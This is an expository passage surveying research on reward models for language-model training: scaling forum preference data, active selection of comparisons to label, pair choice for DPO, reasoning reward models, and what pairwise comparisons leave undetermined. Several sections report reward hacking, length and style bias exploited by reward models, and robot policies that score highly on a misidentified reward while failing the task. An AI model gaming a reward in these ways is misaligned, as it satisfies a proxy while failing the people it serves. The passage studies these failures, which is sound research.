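*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes already cast on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different net votes and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had trained reward models on forum data in 2021, but they had only about 5,000 human comparisons for testing the benefit.

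The choice of forum affected scores. With 800,000 pairs from each source and the same 7-billion-parameter base model, training on StackExchange gave an average RewardBench score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on pairs from the mathematics site alone gave 83.3, although RewardBench also covers chat, safety and code. Voters on a mathematics site evidently reward some qualities that also matter in other kinds of answers.

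The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, or about 30 billion tokens, without repeating any pair. It measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test during training.

| Kind of test | What the pairs contain | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A good response and one with a planted error, or one that is well written but off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls steadily at all three model sizes |
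| Objective | Correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, improvement on some tests at 7 billion and on all six at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4 judgements | Loss levels off early or rises at all three sizes |

Answer length helps explain the steady gains on adversarial tests. On StackExchange, longer answers tend to get more votes. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly constant, while the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The model can learn from a few pairs that longer answers usually win, but it needs far more to find the features that explain the exceptions.

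More votes did not improve every ability. As training continued, the larger models became worse at accepting harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

Training on the forum votes also helped prepare the model for training on ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a larger mixture from the RLHFlow project, with and without training on the forum votes first. The table gives the accuracy of each version, adjusted for response style.

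| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena votes | Mathematics | Planted flaws (OffsetBias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7K pairs | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 83.1 → 89.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 100K pairs | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 87.3 → 88.1 |
| RLHFlow, 800K pairs | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

The smallest dataset benefited most from forum training, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between 7K and 800K pairs in mathematics, but only a little over half on Arena votes. Results on safety tests were mixed, with several small declines.

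The benefit also carried over to reinforcement learning. When the team trained its 32-billion-parameter QwQ model this way, replacing an ordinary reward model with a forum-trained one raised QwQ's score on an internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. Creative writing is a matter of taste, so forum votes may still help with subjective tasks despite the flat results on subjective tests.

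### Why the two studies seem to disagree about taste

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Both teams tested their models on PPE Preference, a benchmark of about 16,000 such votes. The forum-trained models stopped improving on it early, while Skywork's accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 62.2% after training on 80,000 pairs to 77.3% after 26 million.

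Wang and colleagues attribute part of their flat result to the voters' taste for long, heavily formatted answers. During training, their models came to rely less on length and formatting, while the test labels still favored both. To correct for this, the team predicted each vote from the reward model's score gap and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one, so style had been hiding a benefit of model size. More training data still brought no improvement. In the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models, the correction changed accuracy on Arena votes by only 0.5 to 3 points, far less than Skywork's gain of 15.

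Some of the votes are wrong. In one example, the voter chose a false proof about divisibility over a correct counterexample, and the forum-trained model lost a point for preferring the counterexample. The judge's instructions also affect results. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses, results on Arena Hard kept improving until about 10 million training pairs, while results on AlpacaEval peaked at 0.6 million. Arena Hard's judge is told to value conciseness, but AlpacaEval's judge has no such instruction and tends to favour long answers.

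Curation could explain more of the difference, since Skywork checked its labels and the forum data was mostly raw. But when Wang and colleagues filtered 2 million StackExchange pairs with two strong reward models, accuracy on Arena votes rose only from 63.1% to 63.6%. Filtering the Quora data helped much more, raising the RewardBench average from 69.0 to 85.4.

The two teams interpret rejected pairs differently. The Alibaba team trained models on StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected, and the models ranked about 38% of Arena votes correctly. Reversing their choices would have given about 62%, nearly the same as training on the accepted pairs. The team concluded that the filter had selected votes matching its own preferences rather than removing noise. The Skywork team has better grounds for calling its rejected labels wrong, because people usually agreed with the reversed labels.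 Its filter had learned from human-verified pairs. When the team used its two older reward models as the filter instead, people agreed with only 60% of the reversed labels.

Similarity between the training data and the test probably matters too. Of the public datasets Liu and colleagues tested separately, 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave the highest accuracy on PPE Preference, at 69.4%. If the base model was the same, the gain from these votes is almost half of the rise from 62.2% to 77.3%. But training on them gave an average of only 61.7 across the seven benchmarks, so the model learned more about what Arena users prefer than about what makes an answer good in general. The 40-million-pair pool drew on most of the well-known public datasets and probably contains some of these votes.

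The team removed training pairs whose prompts shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt, and a stricter search later found no remaining copies. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the test, but it could still have learned the habits of Arena users from other votes on the same site.

The choice of base model matters more than either team suggests. The table below compares their results on Arena votes, with no correction for style.

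| Base model | Preference data | Accuracy on Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer2, 7K pairs | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLHFlow, 800K pairs | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 million forum pairs, then RLHFlow | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Skywork, 26 million pairs | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork, 26 million pairs | 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Skywork, 26 million pairs | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, 80K pairs | 62.2 |
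| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, 26 million pairs | 77.3 |

Qwen2.5 7B, the base model that both teams used, scored less than a point higher when trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs than on the 800K set. This removes most of the apparent conflict between the two teams' results, though their evaluation settings may differ slightly. The large gain appears with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why. Model size alone cannot be the reason, because Qwen3 8B is about as large and does not show the same gain.

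Reward models may favour writing styles familiar from their training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested for this by comparing reward scores with how typical each response was of particular language models. The link accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and between 4% and 16% for individual models. An effect of that size might contribute to the 11-point gap between base models but probably does not explain all of it.

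Skywork's result is therefore good evidence that curated data can improve predictions of Arena votes with some base models, but weaker evidence that it improves predictions of taste in general. The broader claim has some support from a test in which the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with human judges 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. But the Skywork team ran this test itself, and its guidelines for annotators had shaped the training labels.

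Predicting pure taste may require a different kind of reward model as well as different data. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested preferences in creative writing after removing differences in objective quality. Reward models that output a single score were right only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 27-billion-parameter models did worse than 7-billion-parameter ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8%. The test did not vary the amount of training data, so it doesn't show whether millions of comparisons about creative writing would close the gap.

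### Datasets in 2026

Several projects in 2026 have looked for better ways to use existing comparisons instead of building larger collections. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* combined 45,000 human-labelled pairs from Arena with 110,000 more labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. With every pair weighted equally, the combined set did no better than the human labels alone. It did better only after the researchers used a small, trusted dataset to learn a weight for each pair.

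The same project shows how little a model can learn about an unfamiliar subject from a large dataset. A small reward model trained on about 155,000 Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding comparisons, compared with 0.693 for giving both responses equal scores. Reweighting the same votes lowered the loss to 0.557 without adding any pairs.

*RightDiff* started with about 109,000 pairs and used 50,000 for initial training and only 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The 5,000 were pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The model learns little in reinforcement learning from pairs it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt earns the same reward.

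Other researchers are looking for sources that could grow without paid annotation. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations between users and chatbots, without any human-annotated preference pairs. Its models matched or exceeded conventional ones on several benchmarks. The results suggested that larger models would do better still, but the team lacked the computing power to test this.

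Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used no human feedback and instead built comparisons from the beginnings and continuations of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text improved scores on both versions of RewardBench, across base models of different families and sizes. That is about as much text as 5,500 of the forum pairs in *WorldPM*, so the experiment shows that the method works at a small scale, but not yet whether the gains would continue over millions of comparisons.

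## Can the same result be had with fewer labels?

Most preference datasets are fully labeled before training starts, and every pair costs money whether or not the reward model learns anything from it. In active learning, the developer chooses what to label next based on what the model has learned so far. If a reward model already gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred, another label on that pair will almost certainly confirm the prediction. A label is likely to change the model more when the model gives each response about a 50% chance.

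Liu and colleagues, in their statistical account of RLHF, treat reducing the number of labels as an experimental design problem, where the goal is to choose the comparisons and annotators that will reveal the most about the reward within a fixed budget. The mathematics often relies on approximating the reward model near its current estimate, and nobody has fully studied how accurate those approximations are for deep networks. Whether active learning saves labels in practice is therefore mostly an empirical question.

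### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported saving in labels. The team started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects from coding to summarisation, and 1,000 others for the final evaluation. In place of human annotators, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each pair of responses, this model scored both, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability of preferring one over the other, and picked at random according to that probability.

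The team compared four ways of collecting the choices.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When the models learn | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial policy | Once, after all the choices are in | Two random samples |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained policy | From scratch, after every 25,600 choices | Two random samples |
| Online | The current policy | A little, after every 64 choices | Two of sixteen samples, at random |
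| Information-directed | The current policy | A little, after every 64 choices | The two of sixteen samples on which an ensemble disagrees most |

In all four, the choices train a reward model and the reward model trains the policy. If the reward model predicts that a response will beat its rival with probability p, the policy update for that response has the weight

p − 1/2 + ε.

A positive weight makes the response more probable, and a negative weight makes it less so. The paper includes the small constant ε, which it calls an affirmative nudge, because online training without it improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but left a weaker policy. With the nudge, training stayed stable at the full learning rate.

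Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the better response gets a weight of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. A nudge of ε = 0.05 makes them +0.25 and −0.15, which on balance pushes the policy towards what it already writes. A plausible reason this helps is that the policy picks each token from its five most probable options. Pushing up everything it samples takes probability away from the thousands of unlikely tokens it never picks. Without that push, probability removed from bad responses can move to those tokens and produce nonsense.

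The information-directed method adds a way to measure the reward model's uncertainty. The model usually has one scoring layer, or head, on top of its main network, or backbone. Asghari and colleagues added 100 more heads, which increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each new head combines a trainable network with a fixed random one. Where there is plenty of data, training cancels out the random networks' effect, so the heads give similar scores. The scores differ more where data is scarce, because the random networks still affect them.

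For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that one response in a pair will win, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all the heads predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would add little because every head already rates the responses as evenly matched. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and the label will be evidence against half of the heads whichever response wins.

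One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them means deciding which answer is right.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline policy trained on 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from online training itself, because the online method with random pairs also did much better than offline training. The reward model also reduces the number of labels needed. After every labelled batch, the policy trains on 64 more prompts for which nobody supplies a choice, using the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. When Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from the choices,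 without a reward model, the results were not competitive.

Because the choices were simulated, it is uncertain how much of the reduction in labels would carry over to people. The team argues that a simulator much larger than the policy makes choices complex enough to be a fair test. But a single reward model's preferences are consistent, while human annotators differ from one another and change their minds. The simulator also judged the final policies, so the win rates measure how well each method learned the simulator's preferences.

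The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the initial policy,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The curve passes through 50% at n = a, and every tenfold increase in n divides the remaining losses by 10^b. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training.

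A small error in either exponent would change the projection greatly. The projection also implies that offline training would need a billion labels to catch up, which is 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. The curve assumes that the win rate can approach 100%, but on a prompt like the one about drinking water, no policy can do much better than an initial policy that already answers correctly.

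### Why some comparisons teach nothing

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves with a small example that a method can seek out uncertainty and still choose the wrong comparisons to label. It studies optimistic methods, which favour answers that might turn out to be good. In the example, there are three possible answers. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. The method measures uncertainty relative to A but draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy.

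If the first comparison is between B and C, it gives no information about how either compares with A. Optimism therefore favours B and C, the policy samples them again, and the next comparison is just as uninformative. Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays well short of the best one for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the method allows and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, a value close to the one used for InstructGPT, that is more than 10^21 comparisons.

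Comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference policy yields little information if the reference policy is poor, because the new answer nearly always wins. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the latest policy. The total shortfall over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), ignoring other factors. For a small β, this is close to the square root of T, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons.

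The proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, a much simpler setting than a language model. But the same risk applies to the Google DeepMind method, which chooses among sixteen responses from the current policy and so cannot collect labels for a good answer that the policy now almost never produces.

Other theoretical papers propose similar designs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also compares a new policy's behaviour with the previous policy's, in general reinforcement learning tasks. Its algorithm explores by training a policy on a reward function drawn at random from those that roughly fit the data. A second version collects comparisons in batches and requests labels only for the most informative ones. It performed comparably with far fewer queries. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026)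 proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

### Choosing pairs for direct training

In DPO, the policy learns directly from the pairs, so a pair has to be a good training example as well as informative to label. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied which response to use as the rejected one in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. The usual method, as in the Magpie datasets, is to pair the highest-scoring of several samples with the lowest-scoring. They found that this method stopped helping, and often did harm, as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200.

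To find out why, the team sampled 200 responses to each prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Training four models on each of the 21 possible pairings produced 84 policies. The most reliable pairing was a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the best with the worst. When the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the preferred one, the win rate fell to 34.63%.

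The worst of 200 responses is probably too easy to reject. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses produced weaker policies, even though it gave the lowest loss of the pairings whose loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, which suggests overfitting. As a practical substitute, they reject the lowest-scoring of five random samples and use further samples only to look for a better preferred response. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7, so the substitute is milder than the ideal they identified. The method needs no new human labels, but it depends on a reward model already trained on many.

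In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested selection rules for both DPO and reward models. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of each estimate, and a selection rule picked two responses for a language model to judge. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. They treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise.

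| How the pair is selected | Policy trained with DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest gap the estimates allow (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Likely best against likely worst, with some randomness (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

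Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either gap-seeking rule, DeltaUCB or DRTS, produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than a wide gap when training a reward model, which would explain why random pairs did well and why always pairing the same two models did badly. On prompts from the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset, the original pairs produced a better reward model than pairs chosen by any of the active rules.

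InfoMax uses much the same idea as Google DeepMind's method, yet it did worse than random selection for DPO, probably because the two projects used the labels differently. Comparing two poor responses can give a reward model useful information, but a policy trained directly on them learns to imitate the less bad one. Google DeepMind's experiment used the uncertain pairs mainly to train the reward model, which then picked pairs with a wider contrast to train the policy.

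Active selection can also fail to help. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested it in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the widest gap in DPO's implicit reward. It gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

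Selection did help in one unstable case. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average, with huge variation between runs, but with selected pairs it stayed almost unchanged. The differences were much smaller for the more stable models.

Differences in the pool of candidates may help explain why these results differ. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different ability, so a good selection rule could find pairs of responses that differ widely. Oh and colleagues chose among more similar responses from a single policy, and had no ensemble for detecting where the policy's estimates were unreliable. They tested only one selection rule, so a better one might still reduce the number of labels needed.

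### Reward models that reason before judging

Another way to use fewer labels is to learn more from each one. A label doesn't give the reason for a choice, so an ordinary reward model has to infer it from patterns across many similar pairs and can easily learn surface features instead, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict, so it can draw on what the base model has already learned about good answers.

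In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such models in two stages. First, stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained why the preferred response was better in each of about 8,700 labelled pairs, and the new model learned to imitate these explanations. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it did not. For mathematics and code, the model solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For other requests, it writes a list of weighted criteria and assesses both responses against them.

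The team also trained versions that gave only a verdict. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The full dataset combines a cleaned subset of the 80,000-pair Skywork set with about 18,000 pairs on code and mathematics.

| Training | Pairs | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | About 9,000 | 76.6 |
| Verdicts only | Full dataset | 77.4 |
| Written explanations | About 9,000 | 79.2 |
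| Written explanations, then reinforcement learning | Full dataset | 81.2 |

A model trained on 9,000 pairs with explanations scored higher than one trained on the full dataset without them. But with verdicts only, the full dataset gave a score just 0.8 points higher than the 9,000 pairs did, so the explanations had only a small gap to make up. The base model scored 85.8 on RewardBench before any training on the pairs, and explanations raised the 9,000-pair model's score on that benchmark by only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement from explanations was on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

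Explanations also carry over the knowledge and mistakes of the models that wrote them. In one example from the paper, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained without the explanations picks a tidy list. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight, 40%, and picks the other response, partly on the grounds that "vision loss", which is on the list, is not typical of the disease. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so the judgment rests partly on a factual error, which sensible criteria alone can't correct.

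Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, give a better idea of what reasoning adds when the preference data stays nearly the same. They trained DeepSeek-GRM to write principles for each request, critique the responses and score them from 1 to 10. Training used about 1.25 million examples for fine-tuning and 237,000 for reinforcement learning, so this is not a small-data method. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for an ordinary scalar reward model trained from the same 27-billion-parameter base model on almost the same comparisons.

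The differences were larger on individual tests, and each model led on some. DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0 on RMB, compared with 57.9 for the scalar model, but the scalar model led by 66.7 to 59.8 on questions with a verifiable answer. DeepSeek-GRM scored 91.6 on those same questions when it was given the correct answer, so its trouble was mostly in working out the answer, and more preference labels would have helped little.

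Much of DeepSeek-GRM's ability came from sources other than preference data. Most of the fine-tuning examples, about 1.07 million, were general instructions, and leaving them out lowered the average after the fine-tuning stage from 68.8 to 63.3. Extra computation during judging also helped. Summing the scores from 32 separate critiques raised the final model's average to 71.0, and discarding the weaker critiques with a second reward model raised it to 72.8. A scalar model cannot improve this way because it gives the same response the same score every time.

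Generative reward models replace some labels with a capable base model, explanations from stronger models and more computation per judgement. The computation matters most in reinforcement learning, which may need millions of judgements. Two projects try to reduce it. *CAMEL* (2026) has the model reflect only when its confidence in its first verdict is low. *IRPM* (2026) learns from pairs but scores responses one at a time, so policy training doesn't require comparing every response with every other.

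### Errors that an ensemble shares

If all members of an ensemble share an error, querying where they disagree cannot reveal it. This is a particular risk in the Google DeepMind design, where the 100 heads sit on one backbone and learn from the same choices. If the backbone does not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, none of the heads can. They may all score the invented citation highly, and the variance of their scores will be close to zero. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. The same weakness limits ensembles as a defence against reward hacking.

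Random selection would sometimes find such an error by chance. If one response in a thousand contains an invented citation, about 40 of 20,000 random pairs will include one, and annotators who check the citations can mark that response down. The disagreement rule may select none of those pairs for labeling, because all the heads already confidently predict the same winner.

The problem can persist even after the policy learns to invent citations often. Pairs in which only one response has an invented citation would expose the error, but the rule skips them because the heads agree on them. It will tend to choose pairs in which both responses have invented citations or neither does, and a label on such a pair doesn't show whether inventing citations is bad. Developers who use active selection can guard against this by choosing some of the pairs to label at random.

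## What does a finite set of comparisons leave undetermined?

Whichever pairs a developer selects, many reward models will fit the labels equally well but give different scores to responses outside the dataset. Some of these differences would remain even with a complete set of comparisons, so more data of the same kind cannot resolve them. More data also helps only slowly when two qualities nearly always occur together, or when a situation is so rare that the dataset has few or no examples of it.

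### What unlimited data would leave open

Comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open for each prompt x, because any constant C(x) cancels:

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding an offset C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x is harmless when the system only compares responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N picks the same response for any C(x), and the best policy under a KL penalty does not change either.

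The constant does matter when a system compares scores across prompts or across reward models. Suppose a developer sends every response with a score below zero to a human reviewer. Two reward models that agree on every comparison could send the reviewer all the responses to a prompt or none of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when they combined several reward models, because the lowest or median score means nothing if each model has its own zero point. They added a small penalty to the training loss,

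0.01 × [r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected)]²,

which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. The scores then share a zero point, but only by convention: a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones both end up centred on zero. Absolute ratings, such as those in HelpSteer2, can distinguish the two cases.

The same cancellation affects any feature that both responses share. In a statistical survey, Liu and colleagues treat the score as a weighted sum of features and note that comparisons identify only the weights that affect score differences. If both responses in every pair are in English, no number of labels will show how the score should change for a response in French.

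In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data leaves undetermined in sequential tasks, where a reward function scores each step and people compare whole sequences. For a language model, a step is a token and a sequence is a response. They consider the ambiguity harmless if all reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in the intended use.

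If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons of complete sequences provably leave undetermined the reward for steps that can never occur and how the reward is spread over the other steps. Credit can move from one step to another as long as the changes cancel out over the sequence. Comparing complete solutions to a mathematics problem therefore cannot establish which line of the solution earned the preference, though the best policy is the same whichever line it was.

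Inconsistent annotators reveal more about score gaps than perfectly consistent ones. If 73% of choices favour A, the score gap is 1. If everyone always chooses A, the gap could be any positive number. Suppose one reward function scores three responses 0, 1 and 10, and another scores them 0, 9 and 10. Both imply the same order, so error-free choices cannot distinguish them. A policy that gives the best and worst responses equally often averages 5 under both. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 1 under the first function and 9 under the second, so which policy is better depends on which function is correct. A developer who keeps only the majority vote on each pair discards some of the information needed to determine that.

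These theorems assume that people's choices follow the model of choice that the learning algorithm uses, and that the policy will face the same environment that produced the data. If a new environment allows steps that were impossible in the original, the comparisons don't constrain the reward for those steps, so their scores depend on how the reward model happens to generalise.

### When no set of scores fits

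The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a single score. If annotators prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by the same odds, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. But real annotators might judge A and B mainly on accuracy, B and C on length, and A and C on tone. If they end up preferring C to A by 2 to 1, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

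Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the true preferences, giving more weight to pairs that the dataset compares more often. In the example, if the dataset compares each pair equally often, the three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset never compares A with C, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly but predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when C actually wins 67% of the time. The learned scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected as well as on what people prefer.

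The team tested the theory on simulated preferences among 16 items, increasing the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072. When the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the preferences did not follow the model, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores came about as close to the best available scores as in the first case.

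Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is sure to fit if, for each prompt, the process that produces the preferred response is independent of the one that produces the rejected response. Pairs in which one response is an edited copy of the other break this condition. They are useful for teaching a reward model to detect a planted error, but a developer who uses them has reason to doubt that a single score will describe the preferences accurately.

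### Qualities that occur together

Suppose annotators always choose the correct answer, and in 9,500 of 10,000 pairs the correct answer is also the longer one. A reward model that scores responses only by length agrees with 95% of the labels. Only the other 500 pairs can distinguish it from a model that scores only by correctness. Reward models can also combine the two in many ways. The table shows three that add one fixed amount for a correct response and another for the longer response.

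| Points for correctness | Points for length | Score gap in the 9,500 pairs | Score gap in the 500 pairs | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.08 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 95% | 0.20 |

The middle model ranks every pair correctly, but it gives almost as many points for length as for correctness. If its points for length grew with the number of words, a wrong answer that was long enough would outscore a correct one. Pairwise accuracy would not show this, and the difference in loss is small.

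Labelling errors make the models even harder to tell apart. If annotators choose the wrong response in 10% of pairs, the correctness model matches 90% of the labels and the length model matches 86%. More random pairs help, but only one in twenty is informative. To double the evidence, a developer could label another 10,000 random pairs or write 500 in which the correct answer is shorter. If the correct answer were longer in every pair, no number of random pairs would separate the two qualities.

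Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that this kind of confusion can ruin a policy even with plentiful data. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labelled using a known true reward. They then optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the true one.

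| Task | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned rewards gave these failed policies higher scores than the successful ones, which rules out poor optimisation as the cause. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the policy but raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly.

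Unlike robot tasks, which have a few measurable inputs, text has many overlapping qualities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested the effect on text using UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters. They then selected training sets that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated.

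| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

On an ordinary held-out test, accuracy falls by less than 2 percentage points as the correlation in the training data rises from 0 to 0.9. On pairs where the correlation is reversed, it falls by nearly 7 points. Even the model trained on uncorrelated ratings scores almost 5 points lower on the reversed pairs than on the ordinary test, so the training correlation explains only about half of the 10-point gap between the two tests in the last row. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

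An annotator's goal can be confounded with the type of prompt in the same way. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so the labels do not show which answer to a harmful request annotators would have found more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used synthetic labels for the missing combinations to test reward models that were given each annotator's goal. When the goal always matched the type of prompt in training, accuracy on the missing combinations was just under 55% for all three model designs. Including some mismatched examples in training improved all three.

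### Situations too rare to learn

If a situation occurs in one of every 2,000 prompts, a dataset of 10,000 pairs will contain about five examples of it. If each label is right 70% of the time, the majority of five labels will be wrong 16% of the time. With 17 labels, this falls to 4%. The table shows how many random pairs a developer would have to label to expect 17 examples.

| Frequency of the situation | Expected examples in 10,000 pairs | Chance of no example | Pairs needed to expect 17 examples |
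|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 50 | Practically zero | 3,400 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 34,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 340,000 |

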